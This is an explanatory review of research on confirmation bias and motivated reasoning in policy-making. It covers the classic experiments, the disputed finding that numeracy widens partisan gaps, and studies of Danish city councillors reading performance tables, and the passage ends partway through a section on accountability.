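# Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning in policy-making: does being an expert or holding office protect against them?

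## What confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are, and how they are measured

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, whether or not one already believes it. Psychologists have debated such effects since the late 1950s, and most of what they know comes from experiments on students and ordinary citizens. Democracies leave many factual judgements, such as whether a vaccine works or a tax will reduce employment, to officeholders and experts. This is usually justified partly on the assumption that they will interpret the evidence better than other people. Political scientists have begun to test that assumption by giving politicians the same evidence and questions that they give to citizens.

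Suppose a transport official has believed for years that wider roads simply fill up with more cars, though she has no stake in any particular road. When her department wants a review of a planned motorway, she shows confirmation bias if she looks up the widened roads that filled up but not the ones that stayed clear. A mayor who has promised voters a tram line shows motivated reasoning if he quickly accepts a forecast of 40,000 passengers a day but questions the method behind a forecast of 10,000. He had no prior belief about passenger numbers, but he wants a forecast that supports his promise.

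The two biases usually favour the same conclusion, since people tend to believe in the policies they want, but they can conflict. If a minister privately fears that her flagship programme is failing, confirmation bias would lead her to notice every further sign of failure, while motivated reasoning would lead her to explain the signs away.

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor and psychologist, thinks many researchers confuse confirmation bias with motivated reasoning. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) focuses on people's wish to stay in good standing with their own political group. He proposes to detect it by changing what people stand to lose by accepting a conclusion, without changing their existing beliefs. In one experiment, he and his colleagues gave people material on geoengineering, a technological fix for the climate that would spare businesses new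 limits on emissions. Compared with similar people who had read about the need for tighter emission standards, readers with strong pro-market views, who tend to doubt climate change, rated the evidence for global warming as much stronger, while readers with anti-market views found it less convincing. If everyone had only been defending an existing belief, reading about geoengineering should have made no difference.

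### Search, interpretation and recall

Either bias can enter when people look for evidence, interpret it, or recall it later. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews psychological research on each stage. On search, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found that people generally prefer congenial information, which supports what they already favour, to information that contradicts it. The strength of this preference varies a good deal between studies. One study in the review found the preference in experts too, in this case clinical psychologists making diagnoses. On recall, people remember congenial information better on average, but the effect is small and uneven.

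Both findings are hard to interpret, because a committed partisan has good reasons to study and remember the other side's arguments. A party researcher who reads only hostile newspapers may still be highly partisan. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore regard interpretation as the stage with the clearest evidence, and it is also the stage psychologists have studied most. People may misjudge evidence by switching standards, comparing a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave and one they like with how politicians actually behave. They may also put in unequal effort, accepting a welcome study with little scrutiny but searching an unwelcome one until they find a flaw.

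### Three founding papers

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. The students had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set obeyed it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", which is much broader than what most people guess. A student who suspects "numbers going up in twos" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and be told that both sets obey the rule. The student could continue this way indefinitely without learning that 1, 2, 50 also obeys it.

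Six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, many of which did not fit a rule they were considering. The 22 whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four on average. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they proposed still fitted that rule in more than half the cases.

None of these students had any reason to want the answer to be "going up in twos", so their failure looks like confirmation bias without a motive. The failure was partly due to the task, though, because Wason chose a rule so broad that confirming tests would almost never expose a wrong guess. If his rule had been narrower than the students' guesses, the same kind of testing would have produced a "no" fairly quickly.

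*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) introduced something like motive by testing people with opposing views on the death penalty. The experimenters recruited 48 undergraduates, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one in which the death penalty appeared to deter murder and one in which it did not. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters swapped the methods and results around, so that the same method gave some students a welcome result and others an unwelcome one. The students also read criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms.

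Lord and colleagues asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't, and to rate how well each was conducted on a scale from −8 to +8. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Both groups then reported that the reading had strengthened their original view. Lord and colleagues concluded that giving opposing groups the same mixed evidence can increase their disagreement.

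That conclusion has held up less well than the ratings. The students reported their own change of mind, and the researchers did not measure it. Kahan points out that the students had stated their views just before seeing the contrary evidence, so some may have denied being moved by it to avoid looking uninformed. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, the psychologists Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao (1996) found that people sometimes move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often. Some apparent polarisation comes from people who had no view forming one.

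In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) described a mechanism by which people's wishes affect their reasoning. People with accuracy goals want to reach a true conclusion, whatever it is, and use the methods they consider most appropriate. People with directional goals want to reach a preferred conclusion and use the methods they consider most likely to produce it. Kunda was answering critics who had argued in the 1970s that every supposed case of wishful thinking could be explained without any wish, since people might draw flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions fitted what they already believed.

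Kunda's evidence on accuracy goals was fairly strong. Participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, accountability had this effect only if participants knew about it before reading the evidence. Trying harder helps little if a person lacks the right method, and Kunda cites a case where people who thought harder made worse judgements because they gave weight to irrelevant details.

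Kunda also held that people can't believe whatever they like. They need a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer, and they search their memory for one without noticing that they search only part of it. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from earlier work. If motivated reasoning is limited by the ability to build such a justification, experts are less constrained, because they have more facts and better arguments to draw on. Training could make people better at finding the truth or better at defending a mistake, and experiments are needed to determine which it does.

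### When favouring one's own belief is reasonable

Keeping a well-founded belief after one contrary study is not in itself a sign of bias. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, is the standard account of how far evidence should move a belief. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds a person gave a claim before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds she should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

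Suppose someone is 80% sure that public schools do better than private ones, then reads a study whose result is three times as likely if public schools do worse. Her starting odds are 4 to 1. The study multiplies them by one third, which gives 4 to 3, or 57%. She has moved 23 points, quite a lot for one study, but she still thinks public schools probably do better. An opponent who hears only her final opinion could easily mistake her for a stubborn partisan.

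A biased reader goes wrong earlier, when working out what the study found. If he misreads it as favouring public schools, he applies the ratio of three in the wrong direction. His odds then rise to 12 to 1 and he ends up 92% sure, even if the rest of his arithmetic is correct.

In a harder, intermediate case, the reader understands the result but doubts the study. Suppose our first reader thinks that half of all such studies are sound and always correct, while the other half are so careless that their results amount to a coin toss. A finding against public schools then has a 75% chance of appearing if they do worse and a 25% chance if they do better, the same three-to-one ratio as before. She should still end up 57% confident that public schools do better, but she should also conclude that this study has only a 29% chance of being sound. If the same method had produced a result favouring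 public schools, she should have put that chance at 62%.

A reader with no bias at all can rate a study's quality by whether she likes its result, much as the students did with the death penalty. But this model does not justify ignoring the study, or becoming surer after reading one study on each side, because the two would cancel and leave her at 80%. Other models are more permissive. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that the polarisation in the death-penalty experiment is consistent with unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

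Kahan uses an invented example to show how groups can grow further apart in their beliefs even when everyone reasons correctly. Three Democrats and three Republicans read the same study of climate change, and all six agree that its result is three times as likely if humans are the main cause as if they are not. At the start, two Democrats and one Republican think humans are probably the main cause. Afterwards, all three Democrats think so, but still only one Republican does. The study raises the third Democrat's estimate of the probability from 33% to 60%, but raises one Republican's only from 1% to 3%. The other two Republicans have already read the study before the experiment, so it gives them no new information.

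Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how suspicious people should be of evidence that contradicts their beliefs. One view, as Hutmacher and colleagues describe it, is that people's convictions rest on experience and argument, so it is sensible to expect more flaws in evidence against them. The other is that a study's quality has nothing to do with whether the reader likes its result, and that past convictions are a poor standard because people choose which sources to trust. Kahan grants that Bayes' rule doesn't forbid people to weigh new evidence by their old beliefs, but he objects that those who do so will fail to correct a false belief even when they meet valid evidence against it. That failure may do little harm in a private citizen, but it is the main problem when the person runs a school system.

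*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) examines the two standard experimental designs in the field. In outcome switching, researchers describe the same methods to everyone and vary the conclusion, as in the death-penalty study. In party-cue designs, they give everyone the same information and vary which party endorses it. Both designs are meant to change only whether the reader welcomes the conclusion. But switching the conclusion also changes how well it fits the reader's earlier beliefs, and switching the party also changes how much the reader trusts the source. If the groups respond differently, researchers cannot tell whether readers' wishes or their beliefs caused the difference.

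Some designs are better at separating what people believe from what they want to be true. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler asked people factual questions and had them give a best guess, chosen so that the truth seemed equally likely to lie above or below it. He then sent them a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess, and asked how likely the message was to come from a truthful source. Given how they had chosen their guesses, people should have found both messages equally plausible. They trusted the politically welcome message more, which is hard to explain unless they wanted it to be true. In an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024), described by Hutmacher and colleagues, participants stated separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Both answers helped to predict how they judged a study of the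 policy, so beliefs and wishes each seem to play a part.

### The table test

The table test, an experiment in which people read a small table of results with one correct interpretation, gets round part of this difficulty. Reasonable people can differ over how far to trust a study. They have much less room to differ over what its numbers show. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of this kind. Some of them read that researchers had tried out a new cream for skin rashes:

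| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream (298 patients) | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it (128 patients) | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the counts, and had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who did not. Most people who look quickly compare 223 with 107, or 223 with 75, and decide that the cream works. The first comparison is misleading because more than twice as many patients used the cream as did not, and the second because it leaves out the untreated patients, many of whom recovered on their own. The right comparison is between the rates of improvement with and without the cream, and it shows that the cream did harm. Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

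Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities instead of patients. It showed how many cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public had a decrease or an increase in crime. Each topic also had a version with the two column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer but kept the arithmetic equally hard. A supporter of gun control might therefore get a table where the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, or one where the correct answer was that it increased crime.

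The skin cream table is the control. Hardly anybody has political views about rashes, so the share of people who read that table correctly measures how hard the sums are. The political tables use the same sums but apply them to a political topic. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, used the same design with Danish city councillors and even plainer labels. Some councillors compared the performance of "supplier A" and "supplier B", and others compared a public supplier with a private one. Every councillor had answered three questions about outsourcing earlier in the survey, so the researchers knew which answer each would welcome.

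The shortcuts explain how a wish can change someone's reading of a table. When the quick answer is the one a reader hoped for, he has no reason to look again, and he gets it wrong. When the quick answer is unwelcome, he checks, finds that the rates run the other way, and gets it right. The difference, in percentage points, between the share who read a table correctly when it is congenial and the share who do so when it is uncongenial is the congeniality gap. With invented figures for two groups:

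| | Neutral table | Congenial table | Uncongenial table | Congeniality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 45% right | 55% right | 35% right | 20 points |
| Economists | 75% right | 85% right | 65% right | 20 points |

The economists read the tables far more accurately than the citizens, but politics shifts both groups' accuracy by the same 20 percentage points. The economists' error rate is 35% on the unwelcome table and 15% on the welcome one, compared with 65% and 45% for the citizens. These figures therefore show that the economists make fewer mistakes, but they don't support the hope that training stops people from seeing what they want to see. The relative difference may even be a reason for concern, because the economists make more than twice as many mistakes on the unwelcome table as on the welcome one, while the citizens make less than one and a half times as many. A claim that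 experts are "better with evidence" needs to specify whether it refers to average accuracy or to the gap between welcome and unwelcome evidence.

The test can make biased experts look unbiased if the table is too easy, because a group that reads nearly every version correctly leaves no room for a gap. It can show bias only in groups, since each person usually reads a table in only one version and a single wrong answer does not prove that the person was biased. It also covers only interpretation, and someone who reads every table correctly may still be selective about which tables to read.

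Small samples are a more practical problem. With 100 people reading each version, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way for the gap between versions, and about 20 for the difference between two groups' gaps. Officeholders are few and busy, so a study that finds no difference between them and the public may have been too small to detect one.

The table test also does not separate confirmation bias from motivated reasoning. An unwelcome table usually contradicts both what readers believe and what they want, and even someone with no preference about the result might check a surprising sum more carefully than an expected one. A gap shows that something other than the numbers influenced how people read them. That is often enough to judge whether office or expertise protects against bias, but it leaves open what a remedy should target.

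### Who counts as an elite

In this literature, an elite is a person with power over policy or recognised expertise, and the word covers people with little in common. Officeholders, such as elected politicians and senior officials, have power, but many have no technical training in the matters they decide, and few of the Danish councillors were even full-time politicians. Trained experts, such as researchers and judges, have learned methods for handling evidence, at least within their own field, but often have no power over policy. Socially advantaged people have money, good schooling or high status, but do not necessarily have power or expertise. Officeholders and experts often come from this last group, so an effect of earlier schooling can easily be mistaken for an effect of office or training.

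Responsibility might protect officeholders from bias, method might protect experts, and general reasoning ability might protect advantaged people. Kahan and colleagues argue that an ordinary citizen suffers no harm from a mistaken belief about climate change, because one person's opinion changes nothing, but can suffer a good deal for disagreeing with friends and neighbours. A politician's mistake can hurt thousands of people, which should strengthen the wish to be accurate. But politicians also tend to have stronger convictions than citizens, and voters expect them to be consistent. Baekgaard and colleagues thought these opposing pressures were so evenly matched that they declined to predict whether politicians would be more or less biased than citizens.

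Evidence about one of these groups is therefore a poor guide to another. Kahan criticises a study that drew lessons for persuading climate sceptics from 41 New York University undergraduates, 30 of them women, even though the Americans with the most at stake in rejecting environmental risks are conservative white men.

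## Does reasoning ability protect ordinary citizens?

If people misread unwelcome evidence because they reason badly, those who reason well should misread it less often. Kahan and colleagues call this the science comprehension thesis. It holds that most people judge risks by quick impressions, so anyone able and willing to work through the numbers should read a table of data correctly whatever it shows. Supporters of this view usually recommend better science education or giving technical decisions to experts who are insulated from politics.

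Kahan and colleagues favour a rival view, the identity-protective cognition thesis. On a few issues, such as climate change and gun control in the United States, people suffer socially for disagreeing with their own side, and reasoning ability helps them find grounds for agreeing. Someone good at maths can check whether an unwelcome table supports the other side, which someone bad at maths may be unable to do. The thesis predicts that, on these issues, people with strong reasoning ability on opposite sides will be further apart than people with weaker ability. It applies only to issues that have become marks of loyalty. On questions that don't divide Americans by party, such as whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, ability should simply help people reach the right answer.

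### The gun-control experiment

Kahan and colleagues tested the two predictions on 1,111 American adults, using the skin-cream and gun-control tables. Participants also took a nine-question numeracy test, on which the average score was 3.7. Overall, 59% of participants interpreted the tables incorrectly. On the skin-cream table, people in the top half of the numeracy scores were right only 48% of the time, while those in the top tenth were right 75% of the time. When the same numbers described gun control, accuracy in the top tenth fell to 57%.

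The researchers then used a statistical model to compare people who got three numeracy questions right with people who got seven right. The congeniality gap on the gun-control tables was 25 percentage points among the low scorers and 45 points among the high scorers. Party made no meaningful difference at either level on the skin-cream tables. Polarisation was therefore greater among people with higher ability, as the identity-protective thesis predicted.

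The extra 20 points came almost entirely from tables that people were glad to read correctly. The model gives the following advantage of high scorers over low scorers, in percentage points:

| | Correct answer was welcome | Correct answer was unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (± 16) | 3 (± 16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (± 20) | 11 (± 20) |

Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that the table invited shortcuts, and numerate partisans did the harder calculation mainly when the quick answer displeased them. So ability did not make people worse at reading unwelcome evidence, but it gave them little or no help.

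The result was also less certain than its later fame suggests. The 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true figure could have been as low as 4. Ability made most of its difference near the top of the scale, where there were few people. The top tenth of the sample was about 110 people, and only about 55 of them would have seen a gun-control table.

### Attempts to repeat it

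Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, counted four successful replications. One was by Kahan and Peters themselves, with 1,596 participants, and another used a table about climate change with 504 Australians. Three years later the balance looked different. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, listed the Australian study as the one independent success, against six failures and three studies with mixed results. They put a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) among the mixed ones, although other researchers cite it as a failure. (In a preregistered study, researchers publish their plan of analysis before they collect the data.)

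Connor and colleagues replaced gun control with a strict border policy that was supposed to reduce radicalisation among recent immigrants. Their 746 participants, mostly British, first spent ten minutes researching the topic online, which the researchers hoped would make them think more critically. Participants who favoured equality and collective responsibility did worse when the correct answer was that the strict policy worked, so politics did affect how people read the table. But there was no sign that this effect grew or shrank with numeracy.

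This study is weak evidence against Kahan and colleagues' finding. The researchers planned for 1,600 participants but could afford fewer than half that number. Every participant also did the online research, which may have changed the result. The numeracy test was easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it did little to separate very able people from fairly able ones.

Stagnaro and colleagues ran a stronger test with 2,355 people, about twice the original number, from a national panel chosen by random sampling. They chose this method because Kahan and Peters had argued that replications failed by relying on small samples of easily recruited people who were not typical Americans. They also checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel would be representative enough. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability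 or taxation, with the same numbers as in the original experiment.

People were 9.3 points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate overall, but the estimated change in this gap with numeracy was almost exactly zero. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was smaller among more numerate people: 2 points for those above the median in numeracy and 19 points for those below it, though this difference could be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, in which the gap grew with numeracy, and that could also be due to chance.

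Stagnaro and colleagues also asked people beforehand what they believed about the topic, so they could roughly separate the effect of party from that of earlier beliefs. People were 6 points more accurate when the answer matched what they already believed. After allowing for this, they were still 8 points more accurate when the answer matched their politics. Neither effect depended on numeracy.

The partisan gap does not appear on every divisive topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them. On climate change, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that more numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart, but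 that the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how strongly people favoured their own side.

Together, these results make it unlikely that reasoning ability generally widens the gap by anything like 20 points, and they give almost no support to the idea that ability closes it. The best-supported finding is that people who reason better make fewer mistakes, but politics shifts their answers about as much as everyone else's.

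### When ability might make things worse

The largest recent European study suggests why the effect of ability might vary by topic. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, begin with a simple model of someone deciding whether a news item is true. By thinking harder, she can raise the chance *q* that her own judgement is right, starting from one half. She gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer that she welcomes, 1 − *v* for a correct answer that she doesn't, and nothing for a wrong answer. So *v* measures how much she minds unwelcome truths. Thinking has a cost *C*(*q*), which is divided by her ability *θ*, because able people find it easier. If half of all items are welcome, her expected reward is

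½*q* + ½*q*(1 − *v*) − *C*(*q*)/*θ*.

She could also skip the thinking and always give the answer she likes. That would be right half the time and earn her ½.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cost of thinking is 2(*q* − ½)² and *v* is 0.4. If a person with ability 1 thinks, her best choice is to continue until she is right 70% of the time. This earns her only 0.48, so she is better off following her wishes. A person with ability 2 can reach 90% and earn 0.56, so she works out the truth, and ability protects her. But if the abler person also cares twice as much, with *v* at 0.8, the most she can earn by thinking is 0.39, and she follows her wishes too. In this model, ability therefore narrows the average gap as long as able people don't hold stronger convictions than others. If they do, ability can widen the gap.

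Cefala and colleagues gave 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK a quiz of 16 news items, mostly on immigration, climate change, inequality and science. One item asked British participants whether more than 20% of the UK population was Muslim. The correct answer was no, which was unwelcome to people whose other answers showed that they opposed immigration. Participants got about half of all items right, but only 40.5% of those where the truth was unwelcome, which was 18 percentage points lower than where it was welcome.

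Reasoning ability and education raised scores on unwelcome and welcome items by similar amounts, so the gap between the two stayed much the same. Each extra correct answer on a 12-question test of abstract reasoning added about 1.1 points on unwelcome items and 1.2 on welcome ones. Each step on a five-step scale of education added 1.6 and 1.7 points. Moving from the bottom to the top of both scales would therefore add about 20 points, roughly what a person gained from the truth being on her side.

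Science was the exception, as more educated people showed a larger gap on these items, which covered public health and subjects that attract conspiracy theories. Cefala and colleagues found that more educated people held stronger opinions on science, and their model no longer predicts that ability helps when this is so. They also suggest that people reason with more bias on complex topics in general, partly because their quiz was harder than earlier ones and produced a larger gap. That comparison is shaky, since the earlier studies used different questions and mostly American samples.

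A news quiz also measures what people have heard. Someone who reads only newspapers hostile to immigration will know more of the facts that suit that side, without reasoning badly about any of them. To check for this, the researchers repeated the quiz and gave participants a report on each item, which participants knew had a three-in-four chance of being right. People were less willing to drop a welcome answer than an unwelcome one when the report contradicted it, so exposure did not explain the whole gap. On science items, this reluctance was stronger among people with higher test scores.

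### The size of the bias and its link to intelligence

The table test is only one way of measuring partisan bias. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants, who judged information that was identical except for which political side it favoured. The average correlation between information favouring a person's side and that person judging it favourably was 0.245. If people had simply judged the information right or wrong, and had judged it right half the time, this would mean a gap of about 25 percentage points between information that favoured their side and information that didn't. The correlations for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were nearly the same. Guay and Johnston (2022), whose experiment Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined, also found little evidence that one side was more biased.

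The pooled estimate of 0.245 probably overstates biased reasoning. Many of the experiments, including the death-penalty one, asked people to rate the quality of a study or an argument, and even an unbiased reader may rate an unwelcome study lower. Stagnaro and colleagues' table test left less room for reasonable disagreement and found a gap less than half as large.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich reached a similar view of ability. In *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability* (2007), he and Richard West asked more than 1,400 university students to judge factual claims that touched on their own lives. Smokers, for example, judged a claim about the harm done by second-hand smoke. The students tended to favour the answer that suited them, and eight comparisons gave very little evidence that the more able students did so less. University students are a fairly able group, so the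 study could have missed a difference that appears only across the whole population. But in a 2013 review covering many kinds of task, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak again found that this bias had very little relation to intelligence. The bias is unusual in this respect, because intelligent people avoid many other reasoning errors more often.

### Paying people for correct answers

Some of the apparent bias in these studies may not reflect what people believe. A Republican who knows that the budget deficit fell under President Clinton may still tell a pollster that it rose, because the survey lets her criticise a Democrat. Political scientists call this partisan cheerleading. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested for it by offering some participants small payments for correct answers, which gave them a reason to set party loyalty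 aside. The payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller sum to people who admitted that they did not know, the gap fell by about 80%. Many people apparently had no firm belief about the facts and had been giving whichever answer favoured their party.

Kahan and colleagues did not pay for correct answers in the gun-control experiment, so some numerate partisans may have seen what the table showed and refused to say so. But cheering can't explain the whole pattern. If partisans were only cheering, the less numerate ones should have done as well as the numerate ones when the correct answer was also their party's answer, because they could get it right without doing any sums. They did 21 to 32 points worse.

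Payment also has much less effect when the task requires reasoning. In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), participants judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. Their ideology affected their answers only when the content was political rather than neutral, and bonuses for correct answers did not reduce the effect. Cefala and colleagues found their 18-point gap even though they paid for correct answers, but they had no unpaid group for comparison. They also paid only one euro or pound for each correct answer to two randomly chosen items, so larger sums might have had more effect.

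One possible explanation for these results is that people paid for accuracy stop giving answers they know are doubtful but still make mistakes they don't notice. Someone who stops checking a table because she likes the quick answer thinks she has already earned the bonus, so it gives her no reason to keep checking.

### What to expect of officeholders and experts

If officials and researchers differ from the average citizen only in being cleverer, they should misread fewer tables, but their congeniality gap should be about as wide as the public's. Even the most numerate people in the country, if appointed as ministers, could read welcome figures more accurately than unwelcome ones.

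Elites differ from the public in more than reasoning ability. In Cefala and colleagues' model, the strong convictions typical of politicians can cancel the benefit of that ability. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen to experts, whose deep knowledge of a subject can strengthen their wish to reach conclusions that suit them. This would make elites more biased than the public on the subjects closest to their work, even if they are less biased elsewhere.

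The payment experiments suggest that officials may be less biased when they make decisions than when they answer researchers' questions. An official who decides on a budget has a reason to get the answer right, and may drop a party line that she would happily repeat in a survey. But real consequences should help mainly with insincere answers, because an official who sincerely misreads a table will act on her mistake.

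## Elected politicians reading performance data

Denmark's 98 city councils run schools, childcare and elder care, and their budgets make up about half of the country's public spending. Councillors regularly vote on whether to outsource a service to a private company, a question that has divided Danish parties for more than two decades. Comparing suppliers is part of their job, so they are a good group for testing whether public office protects people from bias.

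In November 2014, Baekgaard and colleagues emailed a survey to all 2,445 councillors, and 954 (39%) took part. Two years later the researchers gave the same survey to 1,006 citizens, chosen to match the Danish population in age, gender and place of residence. On the questions about outsourcing, councillors favoured public provision slightly more than citizens did, and about a quarter of councillors had the highest possible score for it.

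### Schools and roads

Each participant read a table about either schools or road maintenance. The school table gave the number of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two invented schools, with 84% satisfied at one and 75% at the other. The instructions added that the two schools had very similar pupils and parents, which removed one good reason to doubt the comparison.

When the suppliers had neutral labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors picked the better one, and their views on private provision made no difference. The regression results for citizens imply that about 65% of them did so. With the suppliers labelled public and private, the regressions imply these shares of correct answers among the most committed supporters of each side:

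| Better supplier in the table | Councillors, congenial | Councillors, uncongenial | Citizens, congenial | Citizens, uncongenial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% | 87% | 40% |
| Public school | 92% | 42% | 90% | 25% |
| Private road supplier | 89% | 38% | 72% | 42% |
| Public road supplier | 84% | 61% | 77% | 63% |

The Danish councillors' gaps of 24 to 51 percentage points aren't comparable with the 9-point gap that Stagnaro and colleagues found among Americans. The Danish figures compare people at the two ends of the scale, while the American figure is an average over people with all sorts of views. Councillors with milder views would show a smaller gap.

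Three of the councillors' four gaps were too large to attribute to chance. The exception was the gap for the table in which the public road supplier did better. Among citizens, only the school tables produced a clear gap. Baekgaard and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between councillors and citizens, but only about 120 people from each group read each version, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

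Committed councillors read the unwelcome tables on schools correctly more often than committed citizens, by 16 or 17 percentage points, but did slightly worse than them on roads. One of the road tables may have split councillors so sharply because they have to decide who maintains the roads, while most citizens probably don't care much.

The councillor experiments built on *Interpreting Performance Information*, an earlier study of citizens. Its basic effect held up in one replication, by Brogaard and colleagues (2023), according to FORRT, which keeps a public record of attempts to repeat published studies.

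Real performance data rarely have a single right answer, so people can also reach the conclusion they want by choosing which measure matters most. *Let's look at the facts*, Christensen's (2018) doctoral dissertation, describes a further experiment from the same 2014 survey. Councillors compared two schools, one with better test scores and the other with happier pupils, and said which performed better overall. When the schools were anonymous, supporters of public provision tended to put pupils' wellbeing first, and supporters of private provision tended to put test scores first. When the school with the better test scores was identified as public, the two sides swapped priorities. They could do this without misreading any numbers, so checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the bias.

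### Adding more evidence

A single table may be too easy to dismiss. The political scientists David Redlawsk, Andrew Civettini and Karen Emmerson found in 2010 that a little unwelcome information strengthened people's existing attitudes, but that people revised those attitudes once enough of what they read was unwelcome. Baekgaard and colleagues similarly predicted that a larger amount of consistent evidence would narrow the gap among councillors.

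To test this, they gave all 954 councillors a table about rehabilitation after injuries, and varied its length. The shortest version had one row. In one form of it, a public provider had succeeded with 206 of 275 patients who had torn a knee ligament, and a private provider with 106 of 127. Longer versions added two or four more rows, for injuries such as broken elbows. In every row one provider succeeded with about 75% of patients and the other with about 83%, and the same provider was always ahead. The councillors' gap changed as follows:

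| | One row | Three rows | Five rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private provider did better | 28 points | 50 points | 50 points |
| Public provider did better | 39 points | 42 points | 57 points |

The extra rows mainly helped councillors whose views matched the data. When the private provider did better, the share of the strongest supporters of private provision who read the table correctly rose from 77% to 92%. Among the strongest supporters of public provision, it fell from 49% to 42%, a drop that could be due to chance.

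The case that more evidence makes politicians more biased is weaker than these figures suggest. Only one comparison was statistically significant, the one between one row and five when the private provider did better. The councillors' gap also grew when the public provider did better, but not significantly. The citizens' regression results imply that their gaps narrowed slightly between one row and five, from 42 to 33 points when the private provider did better and from 68 to 60 when the public one did. The councillors had smaller gaps than the citizens with one row. With five rows, their gap was much wider than the citizens' when the private provider did better and about the same when the public one did, but this contrast between the groups could also be chance. The experiment still undermines the hope that more evidence will bring opposed politicians together.

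Baekgaard and colleagues offer several explanations for the growing gap. More unwelcome numbers may cause more discomfort and so make people more eager to explain them away. A longer table also takes more careful thought, which, in Kahan's view, some people use to defend their side. Christensen considers information overload a plausible explanation. Five rows require five comparisons, and a councillor who finds this too much may rely on the column headings "public" and "private" instead. If Christensen is right, showing the success rates as percentages might shrink the gap considerably, but none of these experiments tested that.

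### Having to justify the answer

Accountability was a promising remedy. In 1983 Philip Tetlock called it a "simple, but surprisingly effective, social check on many judgmental shortcomings". People who expect to have to explain their reasons tend to anticipate objections and take more seriously the possibility that they are wrong. In experiments on ordinary people, accountability reduced overconfidence and the tendency to overrate one's own performance. Some political scientists therefore proposed making policymakers justify their reading of the evidence.

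Earlier research had already given reasons to doubt that accountability would protect politicians from bias. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. They warned that the biased answer may also be the easiest one to justify. Tetlock and two colleagues had found in 1989 that people who had already committed themselves on a political issue, as politicians routinely do in public, thought about it in less complex terms when they had to justify their views.

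Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested the idea with 889 councillors from the 2014 survey and 2,109 citizens. Baekgaard and colleagues had therefore tested largely the same councillors, so the two studies are not independent evidence about politicians. The new table compared two suppliers of elder care. The better one had 83 satisfied and 17 dissatisfied users, and the other had 127 satisfied and 43 dissatisfied.

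Some participants simply chose the better supplier. Others learned before they saw the table that they would have to write up to three lines defending their choice to "a person who thinks that the other supplier performs best". The results below are for the most committed people on each side, and the citizens are those who passed a check that they were paying attention:

| | Congenial | Uncongenial | Gap |
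|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Citizens, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Citizens, justification | 81% | 47% | 34 points |
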